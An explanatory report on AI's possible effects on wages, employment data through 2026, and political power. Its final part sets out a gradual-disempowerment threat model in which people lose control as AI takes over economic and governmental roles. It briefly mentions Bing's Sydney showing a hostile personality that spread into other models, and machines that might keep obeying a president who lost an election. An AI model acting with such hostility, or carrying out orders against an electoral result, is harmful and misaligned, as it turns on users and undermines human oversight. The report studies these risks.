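Wages in cognitive occupations fall slowly. Each year they fall only halfway to the level at which employers would hire everyone who wants such a job. Until wages reach that level, employers want fewer workers than are available. They first leave positions empty when people quit, and then lay off the workers they still don't need.

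Changing occupation is also hard, since a software engineer can't become an electrician in a month. In ordinary times, a job search outside a worker's own group is an estimated 17 percent as effective as one inside it, based on US data about people who found jobs from 2010 to 2019. Korinek and colleagues lower this figure to 8 percent in the substantial scenario and 4 percent in the extreme one, because many people would be searching at once for jobs that other employers had not yet created.

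Finally, growing occupations can't recruit and train everyone immediately. Each month employers advertise a tenth, a quarter or half of the extra positions they want to fill, depending on the scenario. They advertise fastest in the extreme scenario, so its high unemployment comes from the size of the displacement and the difficulty of changing occupation, not from slow advertising.

### The three scenarios for 2030

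The model gives these results for the start of 2030:

| Result | Without AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output compared with the path without AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Annual growth of output | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive wages compared with the path without AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages compared with the path without AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
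| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | – | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment among workers from cognitive jobs | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment among all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The modest scenario would be hard to notice in national statistics. In the substantial scenario, the labour share falls by about four points in four years, nearly as much as in the four decades after 1980. The extreme scenario has no precedent. Even after the 2008 financial crisis, annual unemployment peaked at slightly below 10 percent.

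In the extreme scenario, AI does 30 percent of the work that people used to do, and nine tenths of that is automation. AI therefore takes over 27 percent of all workers' tasks, or about 43 percent of the tasks in cognitive occupations. Because a larger economy needs more of the cognitive work that remains, the model's equations imply that employers would eventually want only about 23 percent fewer cognitive workers, and 39 percent more workers in other occupations.

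By 2030 the move from cognitive jobs to other occupations is far from complete. Of every 100 people in the labour force, about 13 have left cognitive jobs, but the number working in other occupations has risen by only about 5. The other 8 are unemployed, in addition to the 4 who would have been unemployed anyway. Builders, nursing aides and drivers are scarce, so they earn a third more than they would have otherwise, while office workers are plentiful and earn less.

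For every $100 the economy would have produced without AI, it now produces $132. Workers receive 45 percent of this, or just under $60, which is almost exactly what they would have received without AI. Owners of capital receive about $73 instead of $40. The average wage is 9.7 percent higher, but this average includes only people who still have jobs. Total pay in cognitive occupations is 31 percent lower, and workers in other occupations gain nearly as much as cognitive workers lose.

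### How far to trust the numbers

Korinek and colleagues don't assign probabilities to the scenarios. They work out what follows from each set of assumptions, and some of their results depend heavily on numbers that nobody knows.

In the extreme scenario, if wages adjusted immediately, unemployment among workers from cognitive jobs would be 2.6 percent, but their wages would be 42 percent lower than without AI. If wages adjusted very slowly, these workers' wages would be 2.8 percent higher than without AI, but their unemployment rate would reach 24 percent.

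The supply of capital matters even more for workers as a whole. The model assumes that when the price of renting capital is 1 percent higher, the economy has 3 percent more of it. If it had only 1 percent more, the average wage in the extreme scenario would be 9.2 percent lower than without AI, instead of 9.7 percent higher. If supply were unlimited at the usual price, the average wage would be 30 percent higher. Korinek and colleagues chose a fairly high figure for the supply response because companies can raise money for data centres worldwide and build them in a year or two. The shortages of memory, chip packaging and grid connections described earlier suggest that the figure should be lower, at least for now.

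So-so automation could be worse for workers than a more powerful technology. In one variant, AI is as capable and widespread as in the substantial scenario, but 90 percent of its use is automation and no new tasks appear. Capital is scarce, and changing occupation is as hard as in the extreme scenario. Output is 7.2 percent higher than without AI, but total labour income is lower. Keeping cognitive workers' income on its former path would take 84 percent of the economy's gain.

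The model also leaves out much of what could happen:

- Robots do not improve quickly, so displaced office workers can still look for manual jobs.
- Unemployed people don't cut their spending in a way that causes further layoffs.
- There are no financial crises, recessions or AI catastrophes.
- Governments do not respond, and voters do not change governments.
- A worker who changes occupation immediately earns the full wage of the new group. In reality, displaced workers who find new jobs typically earn 10 to 20 percent less than before.

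Most of these omissions make the scenarios look better for workers than they might be, although a government could also soften the losses. By contrast, Anthropic reports that some economists who reviewed the work questioned whether occupations exposed to AI will shrink at all, and some saw the extreme scenario as a thought experiment. The first objection is serious because the lawyers in the earlier example gained or lost work depending on the elasticity. It is weaker if AI automates nine tenths of the work it affects, because extra demand for contract reviews does little for lawyers when AI does the reviews alone.

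### When AI can do all the work

In the 2030 scenarios, people who lose cognitive jobs can move to other work. With superintelligence and good robots, machines might eventually be able to do all of that work too. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) examines how wages would change on the way to that point.

"Scenarios for the Transition to AGI" ranks tasks by complexity, which can be measured as the compute a machine needs to do each one. Walking over rough ground takes far more compute than adding up a column of numbers, although people find it easy. As computers improve, machines become able to do more complex tasks, and wages depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to the accumulation of capital.

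A small example shows why. Suppose an economy's machines can do four times as much work as its workers, but only on the tasks that machines are able to do. With an elasticity of 0.5, Korinek and Suh's equations simplify to

output = 1 / (*f*²/4 + (1 − *f*)²)

wage = (output × (1 − *f*))²

where *f* is the share of tasks that machines can do. The equations hold up to *f* = 80 percent, after which output and the wage stop changing.

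| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.2 | 2.6 | 80% |
| 60% | 4.0 | 2.6 | 64% |
| 70% | 4.7 | 2.0 | 42% |
| 80% or more | 5.0 | 1.0 | 20% |

Automation helps workers at first, because machines take over some tasks and people concentrate on the rest, which are scarce and therefore valuable. But as fewer tasks remain, more people crowd into each one. Once 80 percent of tasks are automated, the economy has as much labour for each remaining task as machinery for each automated one. An extra worker is then worth no more than an extra machine, and the wage falls back to 1, even though a fifth of tasks still need people.

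Adding machines can delay the fall in wages. If the stock of machines grew from four to nine times the workforce by the time machines could do 80 percent of tasks, the wage would be 3.2 instead of 1. Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race between automation and capital growth, in which wages can keep rising if capital grows fast enough and enough complex tasks remain. But once machines can do every task, the wage drops to what a machine earns, however many machines there are.

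Korinek and Suh simulate four cases. In the first, machines learn to do 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, and wages and output both grow about 2 percent a year. Two others assume that AGI, which in the paper means AI that can do all human work, arrives in 20 years or in five, the ends of the range that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023. If it takes 20 years, wages rise a little, then collapse before automation is complete. If it takes five, wages collapse after about three years, while output goes on to grow about 18 percent a year. In both cases, the paper's formulas and starting values imply that wages fall to about 36 percent of their starting level.

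In the fourth case, AI quickly automates a large share of tasks but leaves many harder ones. Wages collapse, then start to recover around year nine, when enough new capital has made labour scarce again. The recovery would come too late for many of the people who lost their jobs, but because wages could recover, a fall would not prove that human work had permanently lost its value.

These results change if the model includes resources in fixed supply, such as land and minerals. If they account for just 10 percent of production, wages peak after about 10 years even when automation is slow, and labour stops being scarce after 25 years. Workers do better if AI also speeds up research, because better technology raises both wages and the returns on machines. People might also reserve some jobs for humans, such as priest and judge. With enough of these jobs, labour would remain scarce and wages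 could keep rising even if machines could do every job.

### How the cost of compute limits wages

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) asks where wages would settle in the long run if AI could do all work and compute kept growing. He assumes computers can control machines to do physical jobs. He also argues that enough compute can make up for the lack of a "human touch". A patient might prefer a human therapist to an ordinary AI system, but perhaps not to one that knew the patient perfectly, never tired and was available at any hour.

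He distinguishes essential work, such as producing food and energy, from work that the economy could grow without, such as crafts and hospitality. Machines eventually do every kind of essential work, perhaps alongside people. Employers will then pay a worker only what computers would cost to do the same work. If an hour of an accountant's work takes 10 units of compute, and each unit could earn $3 elsewhere, the accountant earns $30 an hour. People in nonessential jobs that aren't automated earn less than computers would cost to replace them, because a higher wage would make it worthwhile to automate their jobs too.

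The accountant's $30 does not rise as the economy adds computers, so workers' share of income shrinks towards zero. Workers receive half of all income when computers can do as much work as the whole population, and a tenth when computers can do nine times as much. Restrepo cites a long-run estimate of 10<sup>54</sup> calculations per second for all computers combined, compared with 10<sup>28</sup> for ten billion human brains at his highest estimate per brain.

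Restrepo nevertheless finds that workers as a group earn more than they did before AGI. If they didn't, some of them could move to a zone without AI, produce what people produced before, and earn the old wages. Since that option is always open, workers in a competitive economy must earn at least as much in total as they did before.

Restrepo's result is compatible with Korinek and Suh's because the two papers compare wages with different starting points. Restrepo starts from an economy with no compute at all. In the small example above, the wage rises from 1 to 2.6 and then falls by more than half, but it ends no lower than it was before any automation. Restrepo's result also covers only the sum of wages, so some workers could lose a great deal. And it fails if people in the zone without AI need land or energy that AI companies can outbid them for, although he thinks AI would help expand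 the supply of both.

How fast companies displace workers depends on what limits automation. If compute is scarce, companies automate gradually and workers have time to move to other tasks. If compute is plentiful but a task needs a better algorithm, companies automate the task as soon as somebody finds that algorithm, and wages can drop suddenly once companies have automated every task in an occupation. The rapid fall in the cost of AI makes sudden drops more plausible, at least for office work.

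These models are not fully independent of each other. Korinek co-wrote both the 2030 model and the 2024 paper. Restrepo commented on the 2030 model and sits on Anthropic's economic advisory council.

### Whether comparative advantage would protect workers

A common reply is that people will always have work, even if AI is better at everything, because of comparative advantage. The economist David Ricardo used the idea to explain why countries trade. A person has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less other work to do it than someone else would. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Noah Smith (2024) describes a venture capitalist who types faster than any secretary but hires one anyway, because each hour spent typing is an hour not spent making deals.

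Smith applies the same reasoning to AI. Suppose one unit of compute can produce $1,000 worth of medical care in an hour, and a human doctor can produce $200 worth. If the same compute could produce $2,000 worth of electrical engineering, using it for medicine would waste $1,000. The AI should therefore do the engineering and leave medical care to the doctor, even though it is five times as productive at medicine.

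This works as long as compute is too scarce to do both. As the supply grows, engineers run out of projects worth $2,000, and the value of one more unit of compute falls. Once it drops below $1,000, AI starts to see patients as well. If five hours with a human doctor are worth one hour with the AI, nobody will pay the human more than a fifth of what the AI's hour costs:

| Value of one unit of compute | Most a human doctor can earn in an hour |
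|---|---|
| $2,000 | $200 |
| $1,000 | $200 |
| $100 | $20 |
| $10 | $2 |

The human doctor has a comparative advantage in medicine and can find work in every row, but the wage is enough to live on only in some of them. *Why I'm worried about job loss*, a 2026 forum post, makes the same objection, that comparative advantage doesn't predict wages, the number of jobs or who receives the gains. It also doesn't guarantee that people will keep the essential work for themselves. Restrepo points out that in Ricardo's theory, a country much larger than its trading partner may produce both goods, and its costs then set the prices of both.

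Smith replies that compute would not become so cheap. As AI produces more, society becomes richer and will pay more for AI's best uses, which would keep compute valuable and leave the less valuable work to people. Restrepo's model gives this some support. His equations imply that when AI also does scientific research, wages rise with technology, though more slowly than output.

But the human doctor's wage also depends on how much compute the AI needs, and that is falling. If an AI system could do a $40-an-hour job for exactly $40 today, a 13-fold drop in cost would bring its price to about $3 next year. To keep the human wage at $40, the value of compute would also have to rise 13-fold in a year. Compute may not be very scarce, though. Epoch AI estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once using the best models, or billions using efficient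 open models. The American labour force is about 170 million people. An agent is not yet equal to a worker, but these estimates make it risky to count on a lasting shortage of compute.

Smith says that good jobs are possible but not guaranteed. His argument requires a limit that applies to AI but not to people, such as compute. Energy doesn't qualify because people need it too. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but their numbers collapsed once motor vehicles arrived because the land and human effort used to keep horses had more profitable uses. When Smith republished the essay in 2026, he added that it could be read as a case for laws that stop data centres from using too much of the land and energy that people need.

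Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, takes this danger further. Suppose labour accounts for 60 percent of production, capital for 30 percent and land for 10 percent, in an equation of the kind he uses:

output = technology × labour<sup>0.6</sup> × capital<sup>0.3</sup> × land<sup>0.1</sup>.

If AI multiplies the supply of labour by 1,000 and nothing else changes, the wage falls by 94 percent. If capital also grows 1,000-fold, the wage falls by half, because the amount of land stays the same. Technology that doubled output would make up for that, so Barnett thinks wages could stay high for many years after AGI arrives. But he expects technological progress to slow eventually as it approaches physical limits, while AI systems keep competing with people for land and energy.

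In the past, wages could not stay below what people needed to survive, because the workforce would shrink until wages rose again. AI removes that limit, since an AI worker needs only hardware and electricity. Barnett's rough guess is a one-in-three chance that wages will fall below human subsistence within 20 years, and a two-in-three chance within a century. The 20-year estimate depends on AGI and robots arriving soon. He stresses that even if wages fell that low, people could still live well on dividends, government support or charity.

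## What employment data show so far

By December 2026, American employment figures showed no sign of the mass displacement that economists have modelled for a world with AGI. But employment of people in their early twenties has fallen behind in occupations where AI can do much of the work, and economists disagree about how much of this is due to AI.

### The American labour market in late 2026

US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, and the unemployment rate was 4.0 percent, according to the Associated Press' *November jobs report* (2026). Forecasters had expected a gain of about 90,000. But one month's figure means little because payrolls swung widely this year, from a loss of 156,000 jobs in February to a gain of 214,000 in March, as Brown (2026) shows in *U.S. economy surprisingly shed 6,000 jobs in November*.

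The unemployment rate understates joblessness because it leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. Rainey (2026) notes in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that the labour force shrank by 1 million over the past year. Some of those people will have retired. Even if all of them wanted jobs, counting them as unemployed would raise the rate only to about 4.6 percent.

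The largest losses in November were in leisure and hospitality, but AI is mostly used in other sectors. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links the slowdown to high interest rates and inflation. AI investment also creates jobs building data centres and making equipment for them. Rainey says this investment helped manufacturers add 13,000 jobs in November, while construction companies added 8,000. Some of these jobs will end when the building boom ends.

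### Young workers in exposed occupations

National totals can hide job losses in small groups of workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen look for such losses in the records of ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. They follow a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. They rank occupations by exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work a language model could in principle speed up.

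Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell 11 percent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew 10 percent in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, which is evidence against a general collapse in demand for these occupations.

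The gap has opened mainly because companies hire fewer beginners, not because more young workers leave or lose their jobs. The losses are concentrated in occupations where people use Anthropic's Claude models to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where people use Claude to help with their work. One possible reason for the gap is that AI has learned what textbooks and manuals contain, which is most of what a beginner knows, but not what people learn through years of practice.

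The gap is too small to change national unemployment much. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and 57 percent of them were in exposed occupations at the start. Even if AI caused the whole gap, the missing jobs would be at most about 1.2 percent of employment in the sample.

### Interest rates, overhiring and other explanations

Exposed occupations differ from others in many ways, so they could decline for reasons unrelated to AI. The US central bank began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and companies that pay more to borrow tend to hire less. Technology companies also hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. Remote work may make beginners harder to train, and pandemic school closures may have left recent graduates less well prepared.

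Brynjolfsson and colleagues test several of these explanations by comparing otherwise similar occupations. Without adjustment, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth.

| What the comparison adjusts for | Remaining gap for ages 22 to 25 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points |
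| Remote work | 15 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9 points |
| All three | 8 points, not statistically significant |

Interest rates seem to explain little of the gap. Some of the occupations most sensitive to them, such as construction, have low exposure to AI, and the gap kept widening after rates peaked. Overhiring in technology doesn't explain much either, since excluding computer occupations barely changes the results and excluding technology firms weakens them only slightly. During the pandemic, the most exposed occupations gained 13 points on the least exposed by mid-2020, but they have since lost about 30 points, so a return to normal accounts for less than half of the fall.

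Education is the most serious rival explanation, because adjusting for it halves the gap. But the adjustment may also remove part of AI's effect if AI replaces graduates because it can do what universities teach. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat the figures with and without the adjustment as a range, and they do not claim to have measured what AI caused.

The ADP sample might also exaggerate the gap. Among young workers from 2022 to 2024, employment in the most exposed occupations fell 13 points behind the least exposed in the ADP sample, but only 2 points behind in a large government survey, which is too little to distinguish from zero. The two sources give very similar results for professional, information and financial services. They differ most for education, health care and public administration, which may be partly because the government changed how it weights its survey.

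In *You're (not) Hired*, Tucker (2026) uses US Census Bureau records that link employers to their workers, rather than data from one payroll company. Tucker compares industries within states and finds that employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell 12 percent in the fifth of industries most exposed to AI over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release. Up to a quarter of the relative decline might be due to interest rates. Hiring fell immediately after the release, which is hard to attribute to AI because few companies could have reorganised their work around a chatbot within weeks. Companies might have held back on hiring in anticipation, or something else might have changed at the same time.

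The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank in Washington, doubts that AI exposure is driving the weak job market for graduates. Its *Class of 2026* points out that in 2017, long before ChatGPT, young graduates were more likely than they are today to work in jobs that don't require a degree.

### Danish companies that adopted AI

If AI is the cause, companies that use it should have cut back more than similar companies that don't. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) test this in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 exposed occupations, including software developers, accountants and customer support staff. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024.

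Workers who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement earned about 9 percent more than comparable workers who neither used them nor were encouraged to. But the first group already earned more before ChatGPT was released in November 2022. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore compare how each group's earnings changed after the release, a method called difference-in-differences. This removes the effect of lasting differences between the groups and of anything that affects both equally, such as a rise in interest rates. They find no effect on earnings or hours, and their estimates rule out an average effect larger than 2 percent. The result is the same for daily users.

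In Denmark, early-career jobs also declined in several occupations exposed to AI, but no faster at workplaces that encourage chatbot use. The share of early-career workers in these occupations fell by about 0.6 percentage points in two years. According to the data, workplaces that adopted chatbots could account for at most 0.14 points of that decline.

About 17 percent of chatbot users at workplaces that promote the tools reported entirely new tasks, such as checking what AI had written, and 85 percent of users spent the time they saved on other work.

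The Danish comparison is the strongest evidence against the claim that AI caused the decline in entry-level jobs, but it would miss an effect on companies that stopped hiring because they expected AI to improve, whether or not they had adopted it. The comparison also ends before AI agents that could carry out long tasks on their own became widely used, so it provides little evidence about the technology companies were buying in 2026.

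### Unemployment among exposed workers

In March 2026, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at Anthropic, proposed a measure of occupations' exposure to AI called "observed exposure". A task counts towards an occupation's score if a language model could speed it up and people use Claude for it at work. Uses that automate a task get full weight, uses that assist the worker get half, and tasks that take more of a worker's time count for more. Computer programmers score highest, at 75 percent, while 30 percent of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, score zero.

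The measure also shows how much more widely AI could be used. Language models could in theory speed up 94 percent of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, but Claude covered only 33 percent. The share covered by all AI models is probably higher, because the data come from one company's models.

Massenkoff and McCrory use a monthly government survey to compare unemployment among the quarter of workers most exposed to AI with unemployment among workers with no measured exposure. They find no significant difference in how the two rates have changed since ChatGPT's release. The method could detect a difference of about one percentage point, so it would have revealed a white-collar slump like the Great Recession, which would raise the exposed group's rate from about 3 to 6 percent. Comparing the two groups over the same period cancels out economy-wide shocks, but not a shock that hits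 only office work. The comparison would also miss any effect of AI that raised unemployment equally in both groups.

The rate at which people aged 22 to 25 started jobs in exposed occupations was 14 percent lower than in 2022, though the difference is barely statistically significant. This can happen without a rise in unemployment, because someone who has never had a job may stay at university or not look for work. Consistent with this, a summary from the San Francisco Fed, *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, attributes the decline mainly to fewer people moving straight into work from outside the labour force, not to layoffs.

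McCrory updated the analysis in July and again found no relative rise in unemployment among exposed workers, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why...*. He does not expect AI to noticeably raise unemployment within a year. His chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20 percent within one to five years. Both could still be right, since Amodei's forecast runs until 2030.

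### Why layoff announcements are weak evidence

Counts of layoffs that companies attribute to AI are unreliable, because managers can have a reason to name AI and outsiders can rarely check the claim. Suppose a software company doubled its staff in 2021, sales then stalled, and it now dismisses 1,000 people. Its managers could tell investors that they hired too many people, but it sounds much better to say that AI has made the company more efficient.

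A company can also truthfully attribute layoffs to AI when AI isn't doing the work of the people it dismissed. It might have cut staff to pay for data centres, or because customers switched to a competitor's AI product. Other employers may keep quiet about AI to avoid bad publicity, so a total based on announcements could be too low as well as too high. The total would also leave out jobs that companies never advertised, which seem to account for most of the decline in employment among young workers.

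Records of who leaves a job are more reliable. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the rate at which young workers leave or lose their jobs has fallen since 2022, at least as much in exposed occupations as in less exposed ones. They also cite a 2026 study of unemployment insurance claims in California that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed workers with degrees. That could be an early sign of displacement, or it could be specific to California, where many technology companies are based.

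### What the public and economists expect

Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults in 2026 for their model of the economy. They asked when AI would be able to do each of eight intellectual tasks, how widely people would use it and how much more productive it would make them. They also asked whether it would automate or augment work, and how long displaced workers would need to find new jobs. Feeding the median answers into the model gives a result close to its middle scenario, in which AI raises output by about 8 percent by 2030. But opinions varied widely, and the respondents did not forecast output or employment themselves.

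In July 2026, more than 200 economists, executives and researchers signed an open letter asking policymakers to make research on AI's economic effects a priority and to set up guardrails before a transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution", according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*. The signatories included the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Paul Krugman and Daron Acemoglu, and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt.

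The letter is better evidence of concern than of agreement about what will happen, because people who expect very different futures can all want governments to prepare for the worst of them. Acemoglu, for example, predicted in a 2025 paper that AI would add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over ten years.

### A small effect or the start of a large one

Korinek and colleagues say the small effects so far could mean either that AI will change the economy only modestly or that a much larger change has barely begun. Current data cannot settle this, because their scenarios hardly diverge before 2028. They put AI's share of today's work at 1.4 percent in mid-2026. Growing at a steady rate, that share would be about 1.9 percent in mid-2027 if it were to reach 4 percent by 2030, as in their modest scenario, and about 3.4 percent if it were to reach 30 percent by then,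 as in their extreme scenario. Few statistics are precise enough to detect that difference.

Slow adoption supports the first reading. In August 2026, 56.1 percent of the businesses tracked by the payments company Ramp paid for AI, only 0.4 percentage points more than a month earlier. Nolan also cites the economist Ben Moll, who argues that explosive growth would require several things to go right at once, including much faster adoption than any earlier technology had and enough demand for everything AI makes.

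The widening gap among young workers supports the second reading, as does the speed at which AI is improving. A company can also pay for AI for years before trusting it to work unsupervised, so the share of businesses that have adopted AI may be a poor guide to how many jobs AI will replace.

Several observations would help to tell the two apart:

| What to watch | If effects stay small | If a steep rise has begun | Latest evidence |
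|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced workers in exposed occupations | They keep pace with other workers | They fall behind too | No comparable gap in June 2026 |
| Job losses in exposed occupations | Companies mainly hire fewer beginners | Layoffs rise faster than elsewhere | Fewer young workers leaving jobs in June 2026 |
| Unemployment among exposed workers | It moves with everyone else's | It rises by several points more | No relative rise in July 2026 |
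| Companies that adopt AI | They employ as many people as similar companies | They shrink while their output grows | No difference in Denmark in December 2024 |
| Claude's coverage of computer and mathematical tasks | It stays far below 94 percent | It approaches 94 percent, mostly through automation | 33 percent in March 2026 |

AI use and hiring would probably change first, since a company can leave a post empty long before it dismisses anyone. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* tracks employment by age and exposure to AI, so it could show whether the gap is spreading to older workers. A recession would make several of these signs harder to interpret, because companies lay people off in recessions whether or not they use AI. The comparison between companies that adopt AI and similar ones that don't would then be the most useful sign, and it needs to be repeated with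 the AI agents of 2026.

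## What happens to political power and income if labour loses its value

Work gives people political influence as well as wages. Employees can strike, taxpayers can demand a say in how the government spends their money, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. If machines did all the work, people could lose that influence even if the government replaced their wages.

### Gradual disempowerment

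*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control of society without any AI system seizing power. It argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well because people steer them, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems can't run without people, so they have to keep people fed, educated and willing to cooperate. If AI replaces people, these systems no longer need them and also become harder for people to steer.

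Consumers account for about 70 percent of spending in the American economy. Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because they work. A company that lets AI choose its suppliers and investments can decide faster than one that waits for human managers, so competition pushes companies to hand over decisions as well as tasks to AI. People also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which makes AI more likely to take them.

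As labour's share of income falls, companies might earn more by selling chips and electricity to each other's AI systems than by selling food and clothes to people. In the milder version, people live well on dividends or state benefits but have little say in what the economy produces. In the severe version, people lose the competition with AI for land and energy that Barnett warned about, and struggle to afford necessities even though the economy is very rich.

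Culture has depended on people in a similar way. An ideology that ruins its followers tends to die out with them, which limits the harm it can do. AI systems can write, recommend and pass on ideas themselves, so a harmful idea could spread without healthy human followers. Kulveit and colleagues' early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out the same personality even in other companies' models. The argument about culture is the most speculative part of the paper, and one odd chatbot that did little harm is weak evidence for such a large claim.

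The argument about governments has more historical support. Rulers needed taxes, workers and soldiers, which helped bring about public education and wider political rights. A government that taxed AI companies and used AI to police its citizens would need much less from those citizens. Citizens might also find it hard to challenge laws that AI systems had drafted and only AI systems could understand.

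Kulveit and colleagues expect these changes to reinforce each other. The tobacco industry spent decades using its profits to influence laws and public attitudes, and companies that gain from replacing workers could do the same. The researchers say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment. As a start, they suggest measuring it, for instance by tracking what share of major corporate decisions AI makes.

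### The intelligence curse

In the essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare the effects of AI to the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with varied economies. A government that lives on oil money gains little from good schools, because educated citizens add little to its income. Drago and Laine expect AI to weaken the incentive for governments and companies to invest in people in the same way. They think the effect would be stronger with AI, because oil eventually runs out and somebody has to pump it, while AI would keep improving and could eventually run itself.

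Countries that depend on oil or minerals have turned out very differently. Norway gets about 30 percent of its state revenue from oil, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo gets about a third from mining. Norway's oil fund holds more than $300,000 per resident. In the Congo, an estimated 73.5 percent of people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Drago and Laine credit Norway's institutions. The country had been a stable democracy with a capable civil service for decades before it found oil.

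A commenter on the essays objects that the two countries differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove that institutions made the difference. Norway is also an incomplete test because about 70 percent of its state revenue still comes from other sources, so its government never stopped needing people who work.

Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which Drago and Laine also discuss, are easier to compare. Both were very poor in the 1970s, then had a single autocrat for decades, and earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Oman's child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Equatorial Guinea's infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109 over the same period.

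Oman was not a democracy, so broad institutions can't explain its success. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog argue that rulers in Oman and most other Gulf monarchies built welfare states because they faced credible threats of revolt. This suggests that people can do well under a government that doesn't need their work if it fears them. A ruler with AI surveillance and armed robots would have less reason to fear a revolt.

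### Whether voters could tax and regulate AI

People who lose their jobs can still vote. If most voters lived on less while AI companies grew rich, they could elect a government that taxed those companies and shared the money. Pensioners already receive large payments in many democracies, although most of them no longer work.

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expect redistribution to become easier, as long as democracy lasts. They point out that governments now let people keep much of what they earn so that they have a reason to work hard and start companies. Governments no longer need to offer that incentive once machines do the work. Voters also tend to see inherited wealth as less deserved than wages.

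The right to vote might not protect people whose labour has lost its value, because votes count only if officials, police and soldiers carry out the result. Machines that took over their work might keep obeying a president who had lost an election. Pensioners have votes without working, but their countries still depend on the taxes and cooperation of their working children.

Kulveit and colleagues add that redistribution could itself weaken voters. A government funded by its citizens' taxes depends on them, but that dependence reverses when citizens live on government payments. State benefits would solve the economic problem but make people rely even more on the state staying democratic.

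Trammell and Patel answer that power can also come from the ability to cause damage, which many people might still have after their labour loses its value. They think a society could deliberately keep power widespread, much as people started going to the gym once work no longer kept them fit. But they don't describe how a society would do this, and the threat of sabotage seems a poor replacement for usefulness as a basis for rights.

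Jedlička (2026) makes a better objection in *Why do we need social singularity?*, arguing that accounts such as *Gradual Disempowerment* include the feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out the feedback that could stop it. In his view, people would notice the danger, and unions, parties and protest movements would react. They might even react before the technology arrived, as a rumour that a bank is failing can cause a run on a healthy bank. Jedlička calls such a break in society a "social singularity".

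Early resistance would matter because companies and governments still need human workers. A general strike would stop most of the economy in 2027 but none of it after full automation. Voters therefore have a good chance of keeping control if they settle taxes, ownership and limits on automated policing while their work is still valuable. If they wait, they will depend much more on the goodwill of whoever controls the machines. Even if Jedlička is right, resistance can fail or turn into violent conflict.

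### Who would own the machines

If machines did all the work, people's income would depend on what they owned. Trammell and Patel build on the economist Thomas Piketty, who argued in 2013 that inequality tends to keep growing unless wars, wasteful heirs or strong redistribution interrupt it. They think Piketty was wrong about the past. When the rich bought more hammers, there were too few workers to use them, so each hammer became less useful and each worker more valuable. Returns on capital fell and wages rose.

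Robots that need no workers would break the link between investment and wages. Suppose that capital earns 20 percent a year. One family reinvests half of this return and another reinvests a tenth, so their wealth grows by 10 percent and 2 percent a year. After 50 years, the first family has 117 times its original wealth and the second has 2.7 times. The gap keeps growing because the first family's investment no longer raises the second family's wages.

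Ownership is already very unequal. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and probably above 0.9 for shares in listed companies. About 42 percent of Americans owned no shares in 2022. Housing makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of the population, and an ordinary house would gain little value from automation.

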